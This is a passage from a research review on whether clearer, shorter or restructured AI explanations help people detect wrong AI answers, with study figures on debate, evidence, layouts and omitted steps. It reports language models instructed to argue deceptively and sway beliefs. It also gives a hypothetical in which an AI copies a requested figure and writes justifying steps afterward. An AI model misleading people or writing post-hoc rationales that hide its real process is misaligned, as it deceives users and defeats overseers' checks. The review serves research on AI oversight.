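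People judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful (67% correct) than when they found it helpful (56%). They also accepted fewer of the answers, 36% compared with 87%. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, perhaps because the model's text is harder to follow when it cannot solve the problem. If so, rewriting every trace to be equally clear would remove a sign that an answer may be wrong.

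*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also found that people were not best at checking the format they liked most. Fifty people looked at solutions in six formats, and some of the solutions contained one planted error. The most popular format, with 13 votes, had the model state a plan and then carry it out. People located the error in 57% of the faulty solutions in this format and wrongly reported errors in 19% of the sound ones. With plain step-by-step solutions, which got 11 votes, they located the error in 95.5% of the faulty ones and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the sound ones.

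People rated the plain steps the easiest of the six formats to understand, so in this experiment easier reading went with better checking. The result is tentative because each person checked only one solution in each format, and the formats differed in length and detail as well as layout. It does suggest that the explanation people prefer can differ from the one they find easiest to follow, and that ease of following may be the better guide to which explanation helps them check.

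### One advocate or two

Experiments in which an AI system argues for an assigned side show that an argument's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was told to argue either for or against it. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

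The models in these studies were trying to mislead people, unlike a model writing an ordinary explanation. But an explanation written to justify an answer also presents only one side, so the reader sees no opposing argument. AI debate is meant to provide one by having two copies of a model argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer that may be right or wrong.

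In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy on obscure scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the share changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

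Each debate contains one true case and one false one, so someone who believes whatever an AI says gains nothing. This makes the improvement hard to attribute to acceptance bias. However, the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the rise may be a return to normal. When the researchers asked a related question instead of the one debated, the gain was smaller, from 50.6% to 58.4%, and not statistically significant.

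*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. But Carro and colleagues note in their review that short debates failed to help people in the first experiments, and that debate has worked best when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not.

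Two-sided explanations are longer, and because they include an argument against every answer, right or wrong, they could lead people to reject more right answers. In the exam problems, however, people who read two-sided explanations accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, though the groups were small.

Explanations may also add little when people can look things up. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check factual claims using a language model's explanations, search results or both. People relied too much on wrong explanations. Giving them arguments both for and against a claim reduced this problem but did not significantly outperform search results. Combining search results with an explanation was no better than search results alone.

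### Evidence in place of an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with evidence in a task that many offices now assign, checking an AI's work. A language model had read three news articles about threatened animals and filled in a table of facts, such as where the study took place and what it found. The 162 participants marked each of the 15 entries as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries were wrong.

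One group had the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method matched most closely to the entry. The third saw a language model's explanation of the entry and could not open the article. The detection and false-alarm rates below are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

| Support | Time per entry | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
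|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33 s | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| Explanation | 25 s | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

Overall accuracy fell only from 85.7% with the full article to 80.8% with the explanation, and the three groups did not differ significantly. But people with the explanations missed well over half of the errors, which the overall figures don't show. If they had checked 1,000 entries, 300 of them wrong, they would have spent between five and six fewer hours than people who had the article, raised about 50 fewer false alarms and missed about 100 more errors.

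The estimated d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is nearly the same for all three groups, so most of the damage seems to come from a bias toward accepting answers. The explanations raised c, the measure of that bias, from about 0.35 to 1.15. They may also have slightly reduced people's ability to tell the answers apart, but this is hard to determine because people with explanations rejected almost no right answers. When these false alarms are so rare, a tiny change in their rate makes a large difference to d′.

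The instructions may have encouraged this bias by telling participants that "a different AI" would check each entry and explain whether it thought the entry was correct. The researchers had actually asked the same model that filled in the table to justify each entry, though for some wrong entries it explained why they were wrong instead. These exceptions presumably helped people catch some errors, so people might have done worse if the model had always defended the entry. People did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs, but they did place more trust in the AI that had filled in the table.

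The harm was concentrated in entries that summarized several points, such as the main finding. For simple facts such as the location, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy. Irons and colleagues suggest that people prefer to accept an answer when checking it is hard, which fits the idea that overseers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a percentage showing how certain the AI was, and two boxes they could open to see the evidence it had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

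| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People who saw either kind of explanation looked at less of the evidence, as one would expect if explanations discourage checking. Yet they used wrong verdicts about as often as people who saw none, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The figures give a d′ of about 1.0 in all three. (Choosing to do more research is not quite the same as spotting an error, so this value is not comparable with those from the other experiments.)

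The explanations in this experiment quoted the evidence and described how it related to the verdict. Readers could check an explanation against the source passage, and several participants said that a mismatch between the two had alerted them to a mistake. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could also quote selectively, which would be harder to catch with longer documents.

People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of Warren's participants opened both boxes for every claim, whereas most of Theta's users never followed a link to another website. The fact-checking task may also have felt more serious, and its explanations referred directly to the evidence. Irons's participants could not check the article because the explanation replaced it.

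### Why explanations helped with law school questions

The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with suggested answers from an AI system that was right on six. People who saw only the suggestions agreed with 62.5% of the right ones. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 27.5% of the time. When the AI also explained its answers, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

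The explanations helped people recover from the AI's wrong answers, as explanations are supposed to do. People who saw them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so one of the two may be a reporting error. But the gains are large, and people could not have improved on the questions the AI got wrong just by accepting more of its answers.

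Explanations did not help people catch wrong answers on visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 100 people, those who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% of those who saw how likely the AI considered each option, although the differences between the groups fell just short of significance. In a smaller study, 27 people first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left it almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

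The contrast probably arises because an LSAT question contains, in words, everything needed to answer it. A reader told that a conclusion follows from the second statement can reread that statement to check. With a puzzle made of shapes, the reader has to turn the explanation back into a picture before checking it, much like the people who had to trace written directions through a maze.

Wording may have contributed too. Explanations written by experts helped people less on the LSAT questions than the AI's did. People corrected 36.2% of wrong answers with the experts' explanations, and rated them as less clear than the AI's. The two sets probably also differed in content, so clarity may not be the reason, but the result is some evidence against the worry that clear text mainly makes people agree.

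Support of this kind helps an overseer when a wrong answer produces a problem the overseer can find, such as a figure that doesn't fit the conclusion, a passage that contradicts the summary, or an objection that can't be answered. Support that is merely persuasive would read much the same whether the answer was right or wrong, like the water tank explanation in which the pump runs for a while. Plain wording can make a mismatch easier to spot if the text includes the details that would reveal it and the overseer has something to compare them with.

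## What happens when only the wording or layout changes?

The most direct test of whether easier reading helps overseers is to keep an AI system's answer and steps fixed and change only their presentation. Few researchers have tried this, and the two main studies seem to disagree. Simplified explanations made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones in one study, while new layouts helped students find more errors in the other. Both studies used GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, much like the water tank problem.

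### A score that doesn't reward agreement

Zhu and colleagues studied simplified wording, mostly using language models in place of human overseers. These raters judged each answer twice, once with the explanation and once without it. The answers were then grouped by whether they were right and whether the rater had judged them correctly without the explanation, which gives four groups. The balanced verifiability score is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, calculated for each group and then averaged across the four.

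The table gives an invented example with 200 answers, 20 of them wrong.

| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the original explanation | Judged correctly with a rewritten explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
| Wrong | Flagged | 10 | 8 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Right | Flagged | 20 | 14 (70%) | 11 (55%) |
| Right | Accepted | 160 | 152 (95%) | 152 (95%) |

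Original explanations: (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.71

Rewritten explanations: (0.20 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.95) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.63

Overall accuracy falls only from 89% to 86.5%, because the two groups in which the rewrite does harm are small. A rater that accepts every answer gets a balanced score of 0.5, and so does one that ignores the explanation and keeps its first judgement. Explanations score well only if they lead raters to correct mistaken judgements and keep sound ones.

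However, a few mistakes can change the score a lot when a group is small. In the example, two extra mistakes lower the score by 0.05 among the ten wrong answers in the first row, but by only 0.003 among the 160 in the last row.

### Three ways to reword a solution

Three small language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, wrote the explanations. Tulu then rewrote all of them in three styles, with instructions to keep the final answer and the reasoning. The first style was formal, with consistent terms and words such as "therefore" between steps. The second used numbered steps, each with a single calculation or claim, and the third was "simplified".

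That label is a little misleading, because the experiment tests concise writing more than plain English. Tulu's instructions for the simplified style were to remove filler, restatements of the question and repeated values, and to keep every step and intermediate calculation. They did not include using shorter words or meeting a set reading level.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rewrites on GSM8K, MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw confident but wrong answers). The table shows the range of changes in the balanced score across the three models. The last two rows cover methods that add information to the explanation.

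| Change to the explanation | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Compared with other solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
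| Facts checked by a stronger model | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

On GSM8K, where the original explanations scored between 0.74 and 0.77, every style lowered the score for every model, and the simplified style lowered it most. Elsewhere the effects were small and went in both directions.

On GSM8K, when raters had first accepted a wrong answer, they were 10 to 19 percentage points less likely to correct it with simplified explanations than with the originals. When they had first flagged a right answer, they were 6 to 14 points less likely to change their minds. Results for the other two groups hardly changed. Raters did worse on both right and wrong answers, which suggests that their discrimination fell and that acceptance bias was not the main problem.

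The pattern was different in competition mathematics, where raters given Llama's simplified explanations caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the balanced score rose by only 0.002 even though the rewrite had made raters more suspicious.

Concise wording can't fully explain the losses on GSM8K, because the formal and numbered styles also made raters worse at spotting wrong answers they had first accepted. Any rewriting may remove clues, such as the hard-to-follow reasoning that may have alerted people to wrong answers in the study by Palod and colleagues.

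Something similar may happen when developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer. Before Tulu had this training, raters caught 72% of its wrong GSM8K answers that they had first accepted. Afterwards, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's more fluent writing made its wrong answers look convincing. But Tulu's share of right answers also rose from 66% to 82% during this training, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

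### How far to trust the raters

The raters depended on the explanations far more than most people would. They were three fairly small commercial models, and when they judged an answer with its explanation, they had to reply yes or no at once, without working anything out first. In a test on 40 competition problems, 55% of their immediate judgements were correct without an explanation and 85% were correct with one. The 19 university students who judged the same answers were right 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% with one.

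That drop of three points amounts to about four judgements, so it is not evidence that explanations harmed the students. But it does suggest that they mostly worked the problems out for themselves. If so, a change in wording would matter less to them than to a rater who had only the explanation to rely on. The students also saw only the original explanations, and the study did not test the simplified ones on people.

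Zhu and colleagues justify using models as raters by citing their agreement with the students, which was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable for such a task, but people and models could still often react differently to a rewrite.

The scores are also too unstable to justify reporting them to three decimal places. Tulu's original explanations on GSM8K score 0.84 in one table, 0.79 in another and 0.76 in a third, a spread as large as the biggest effect of simplification. Comparing the same answers before and after rewriting should give steadier results, and the GSM8K scores fell in all nine combinations of style and model. But all nine used the same small rewriting model and the same raters, so they are not independent confirmations. A stronger rewriting model might edit better, or it might be better at making wrong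 answers read smoothly.

### Methods that add something to check

The two methods that raised the score both used material from outside the original explanation. The one designed for mathematics first collects other solutions to the same problem. A model compares them with the explanation, identifies where they disagree and which step looks doubtful, and rewrites the explanation to show those doubts. Suppose an AI system answers that the tank still holds 280 litres, but most of the other solutions give 180. The rewritten text would keep the answer 280 but might include a warning that the pump may have removed 300 litres instead of 200.

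On GSM8K, raters became 7 to 18 points better at catching wrong answers they had first accepted. Both of their accuracies on right answers rose or stayed about the same, so the improvement didn't come with a general loss of confidence in those answers.

The method failed on factual questions, and for one of the three models it lowered the score on TruthfulQA by 0.069. Zhu and colleagues think this is because comparing calculations can reveal mistakes, whereas each factual claim needs separate checking. Several solutions may also repeat the same popular misconception, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

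For factual questions, the researchers therefore added a fact-checking step. A model split each explanation into separate claims, and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten explanation included a visible note after every claim that failed the check. This improved the score in all six comparisons.

This is unsurprising, because the rater receives a better-informed model's verdict on each claim. A system that can judge each claim might also be able to reject the answer itself, as with the maze route that turned blue after a wall. The notes are most useful when the checker finds a problem but can't settle the answer, because the overseer then knows where to look. They also create a risk, because people may assume that a claim without a note is true.

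Both methods make explanations longer and more cluttered, with warnings in the middle of sentences, and would probably not improve their readability scores. Yet they improved the raters' judgement where cleaner prose did not, which suggests that the raters had lacked evidence more than clarity.

### Layouts that show one step at a time

The more encouraging study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), gave 125 university students ten solutions each to GSM8K problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The faulty solutions came from an existing collection, where researchers had planted one of nine kinds of error in each, such as a bad unit conversion or a missing step.

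Each student used one of four formats. The plain version was a block of step-by-step text. The other three put the problem and a short summary of its key numbers on the left and the solution on the right, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. One showed the solution as text that appeared one step at a time, another as lines of simple computer code, and the third as a diagram with arrows from each number to the result calculated from it.

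| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. Someone who marked everything wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, which is better than any of the four groups. A layout that made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. With only one correct solution per student, the study gives little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, which they feared would tire people.

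Identifying the faulty step is a better test. A reader who only suspects an error would have to guess where it is, and because the solutions had four to seven steps, a blind guess would rarely succeed. All three new layouts did significantly better than plain text on this measure, by 13 to 19 points. Finding the step is also more useful to an overseer than sensing an error, because it shows what needs correcting.

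The paper reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for identifying the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are presumably copying mistakes. Separate comparisons with plain text support the results for accuracy and for identifying the faulty step, but not for time. No two formats differed significantly in time, and the largest gap between the averages was seven seconds, while individual times varied by about 40 seconds.

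The experiment added the split screen, the summary, the colours and the new ways of showing the steps all at once, so it cannot show which feature helped. No group had, for example, plain text with a summary. The students rated most of the features favourably, but in the code format only 57% gave the step controls a neutral or positive rating. The text that appeared one step at a time came closest to a change of layout alone, but that group also had a list of key figures that the plain-text group did not.

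### Colour and bold type

Another experiment suggests that colour was not the main reason for the improvement. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the important facts in a question and use the same colours where the solution relied on them. With the highlights, people with limited time took about 47 seconds to check a solution instead of 62, and they were better at recognizing right answers. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make them accept it.

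That pattern suggests acceptance bias. Readers may take the coloured links as evidence that the model has used the facts properly, but a solution can quote every figure from the question and still multiply two of them wrongly. In the faulty tank explanation, the highlights would link "15 litres" and "20 minutes" to the question and leave the false 200 litres unmarked.

Matching colours did not help here, so they were probably not enough to help Zhou's students find errors. Those students may have gained more from seeing each step separately, or from having as much time as they wanted.

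Putting key passages in bold did not significantly change how much people trusted AI-written hospital discharge instructions in two experiments with 338 students and 563 online workers (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026, *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*). Participants saw real instructions beside an AI-written version, which was either accurate or altered in three places. They trusted the accurate versions more than the altered ones, though this difference was smaller among people who said they habitually relied on AI. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and did not ask people to find the alterations, so bold type might still affect how many errors people catch.

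### Why the two main studies differ

Numbered steps, which are a kind of structure, lowered the balanced score on the same collection of problems that Zhou and colleagues used, so we can't conclude that structure helps and simpler wording doesn't.

One likely difference is that numbering only divides the text, while the successful layouts also repeated the figures from the question beside the solution. Someone checking the tank problem would see 15 litres a minute and 20 minutes next to a step that gives 200 litres. The simplified style in the study by Zhu and colleagues instead removed repeated values and restatements of the question. This repetition can be the most useful part of the text for someone checking the arithmetic, though most editors would call it padding.

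The readers also differed, so the language-model raters' results may underestimate how much structure helps people. People lose their place in a long paragraph, skim and get bored, and showing one step at a time may help with all of this. A language model takes in the whole text however it is arranged, so a better layout helps it less.

Finally, the two teams used different errors. Zhou and colleagues knew which step was wrong in each faulty solution and kept that error in every format. Zhu and colleagues used the models' own mistakes and relied on a small model to preserve them. For the numbered style, the small model also had to write out any calculation the original had skipped, while keeping the same final answer. When that answer was wrong, the small model may have invented a step that seemed to justify it.

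These results fit the idea that a format helps when it makes a step easier to check, and that rewording helps only if the original wording made checking slow. The problems already used everyday words and small numbers, so simplifying the vocabulary could do little. A contract or a pathology report would be a fairer test of plain language.

### Longer and more persuasive explanations

An explanation's length is easier to vary than its difficulty, and it clearly affects readers' confidence in an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, and some with a short one of 24 to 34 words. Others gave no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am sure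 that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But people did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The chance was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasoning, and the statistical analysis favours no real difference between the two.

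The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so this did not test style alone. But the extra reasoning evidently did not help people. Many of the questions were academic or professional exam questions from MMLU, on subjects the participants knew little about. When people taking the multiple-choice tests rejected the AI's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

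This result also fits the other study that used MMLU. The simplified style did no harm there, but it did on school arithmetic. Cutting reasoning that readers can't check does them no harm and may spare them some unjustified confidence, but cutting reasoning they can check may remove what they need.

Wording can carry useful information. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit with their small models, whose confidence often did not indicate when they were wrong.

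Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the style of the explanations was while keeping length and reading level roughly the same. The 320 participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether that person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

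Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. More persuasive wording did not make them follow it any more often. People who read the extreme versions followed the AI slightly less often than the other readers and took longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

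Having an explanation mattered more than its style, at least for this task. Since the table already contained all the facts, the explanation could only interpret them. Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately only after seeing the main results, so the finding about wrong predictions needs to be replicated.

### The missing experiment on reading level

None of these studies tests whether people catch more wrong answers when an AI explanation is rewritten for a lower reading level with its content unchanged, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

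Google's large trial of simplified texts came close to testing whether easier wording helps readers catch errors, but it measured comprehension, and every text was supposed to be true. *The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned Australian adults to read health information written at different grade levels. It measured their knowledge, how easy the text seemed, and whether they found it acceptable and trustworthy, but not whether they could spot false information.

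Reading level is hard to change on its own. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026), 16 people, mostly researchers, used a slider that made a chatbot's answers simpler or more complex. When they moved it towards simple, all 16 wanted less jargon, but 13 also wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. An explanation with all these changes differs from the original in content as well as wording.

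Language models don't reliably control how difficult their explanations are either. When Panigrahi and August asked for five versions of an answer in order of difficulty, the best model increased the amount of jargon at every step for only 46% of questions. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an earlier model, to write explanations for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Readers who did not know the intended audience identified it about half the time, and the readability scores of the three versions often overlapped.

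Asking for simpler text can also make it less accurate. *ChatGPT and low back pain*, a study of answers to patients' questions, found that only a request for a fourth-grade reading level produced text simple enough to meet US health guidelines, but that request also reduced accuracy. If researchers used such rewrites in an experiment without checking them, the plain versions would contain errors that the originals did not, and any difference in how many errors people caught would be hard to interpret.

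These problems are manageable. Researchers could write two versions of each explanation by hand, confirm that both contain the same steps and the same mistake, and show each person 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Suppose people caught 60% of the errors with the harder version and 55% with the plainer one. The experiment would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers per version, or roughly 75 people per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would actually need somewhat more people, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another, but Steyvers and colleagues recruited 179 people for a test of about the same length.

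## What is lost when reasoning is simplified or summarised?

Outside experiments, simpler explanations are usually also shorter, so they have to leave something out. If the missing step contains the mistake, an overseer won't find it by reading the explanation carefully.

Even a full, unedited explanation can hide an error, because it may not describe what produced the answer.

### A bad step that disappears

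Suppose an AI system calculates an insurance payment after a storm and writes five steps:

> 1. The storm damaged the roof and the gutters, and the repairs cost £6,000.
> 2. The policy does not cover gutters, which make up £1,000 of the bill. That leaves £5,000.
> 3. The customer pays the first £500 of any claim. That leaves £4,500.
> 4. The policy halves the payment for roofs more than 15 years old. This roof is 12 years old, so the payment stays at £4,500.
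> 5. The insurer should pay £4,500.

Step 4 is wrong. The policy halves the payment for roofs more than 10 years old, so the insurer should pay £2,250. An overseer who compares step 4 with the policy will find the mistake quickly. But suppose the overseer sees only a summary:

> The insurer should pay £4,500 for the storm damage to the roof. That is the £6,000 repair bill, minus £1,000 for gutters that the policy does not cover and the £500 that the customer pays.

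The summary reads well and its arithmetic is correct, which may reassure an overseer who checks it. But it omits the roof's age. An editor could reasonably have cut that detail, because step 4 left the payment unchanged and so seemed to add nothing. Without it, the overseer could catch the error only by remembering that the policy has a rule about old roofs.

Now suppose the system had copied £4,500 from the customer's claim form and written the five steps afterwards to justify it. An overseer with the full text could still catch the mistake in step 4, because the policy contradicts that step regardless of how the system got the figure. But the overseer would not learn that the system copies the amounts customers ask for, and so would have no reason to check the next claim more carefully.

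### Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when an AI explanation is missing a step. They showed 800 online workers in the US one explanation each, along with a picture and a short description of a social situation. The explanation led step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour in that situation was morally acceptable.

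The researchers started with sound explanations, left some unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed the meaning of a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest. In other explanations, they added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

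| Explanation | People who reported an error | d′ | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.33 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. They measure how well people told flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. This is not quite the same as telling wrong answers from right ones, because an argument with a gap can still reach the right answer.

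People missed about six in ten omissions, and those who missed one often relied on the explanation. In 27.5% of omission cases, people missed the error and also rated their agreement with the verdict or their trust highly, compared with 14.5% of cases with contradictions and 13.0% with invented details.

People's view of the verdict affected what they reported. Half the verdicts matched the label in the collection the scenarios came from, and people mostly agreed with those. They reported 31% of the omissions in explanations for these verdicts and 48% in explanations for the others. But they also reported errors in 27% of the sound explanations for verdicts that did not match, compared with 4% for verdicts that did. Park and colleagues suggest that some people treated a verdict they disagreed with as evidence of bad reasoning. That would make them more suspicious but no better at finding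 gaps.

Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, an omission gives readers nothing to point to. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to state. Moral verdicts about pictures are also very different from arithmetic, where a missing step may leave figures that don't add up. So the 39.4% may not apply to other kinds of explanation, though omissions may well be the hardest errors to spot in those too.

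All six AI models that the researchers tested also caught fewer omissions than contradictions or invented details. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general request to look for errors to 79% with a list of the kinds of error to look for, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Human overseers might also do better if told to look for missing steps, but the participants in this study got only the general question.

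Omissions matter most for simplification because editors shorten a text by deleting sentences and smoothing the joins. Shortening can also turn a contradiction into an omission. If a summary of Theta's self-contradictory explanation about Brazil kept the claim but dropped the population figures, it would remove the evidence against the claim. Readers also expect a summary to leave things out, so a missing step gives them no reason to be suspicious.

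Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident ones such as "definitely" and "clear". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their stated trust hardly changed, so asking people how much they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the effect.

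These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because people reported errors in an average of 58% of the flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. A confident tone may have made people more willing to accept any explanation, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either way, they would miss more errors. Someone shortening a text may well cut words such as "perhaps" first, which would make it sound more confident.

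### What AI models leave out of summaries

Research on summaries of scientific papers shows what models tend to drop. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the originals, such as a finding about the people in one study restated as a claim about people in general.

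One of the original papers reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This is shorter and easier to read, but it leaves out the dose, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo, which a doctor would need to judge whether the claim goes too far.

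When summarising articles, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Those odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries medical experts had written of the same articles.

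Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict test that counted a change from past to present tense as a broader claim, such as writing that coffee "does not" have an effect when the paper reported that it "did not". They did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. One possible reason models broaden claims is that they rate sweeping scientific claims as more credible than they should (*Generics in science communication*, 2026).

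Simplification can change the strength of a claim even when it keeps every sentence. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, simplify summaries of computer science papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, with instructions to keep necessary technical terms and preserve the strength of the claims.

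One of the original summaries described a dictionary for computers that was "not suitable" for generating sentences directly. The simplified version described using it for this as "not easy", which understates the limitation. The expert restored the original meaning. In another summary, "arbitrary threshold" became "chosen limit", so readers were no longer told that there was no particular reason for the number.

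The model's versions scored as easier to read on readability formulas, at grade 12.1 compared with 13.0 for the experts' versions. Im and Färber give examples of how the model can distort a claim's meaning, but they did not count how often it did. They also did not ask the intended readers to judge the experts' versions.

People also leave out information on purpose when they simplify. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes the guidelines for plain-language summaries at Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Under these guidelines, writers remove statistics such as confidence intervals and p-values but keep the number of participants. That suits most patients, but an overseer checking whether a result could be due to chance would need the statistics.

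Careful checking, like the claim-by-claim comparison in Google's trial, can reduce these losses. But if the original explanation misrepresents how the model reached its decision, an accurate rewrite will misrepresent it too.

### The traces people prefer

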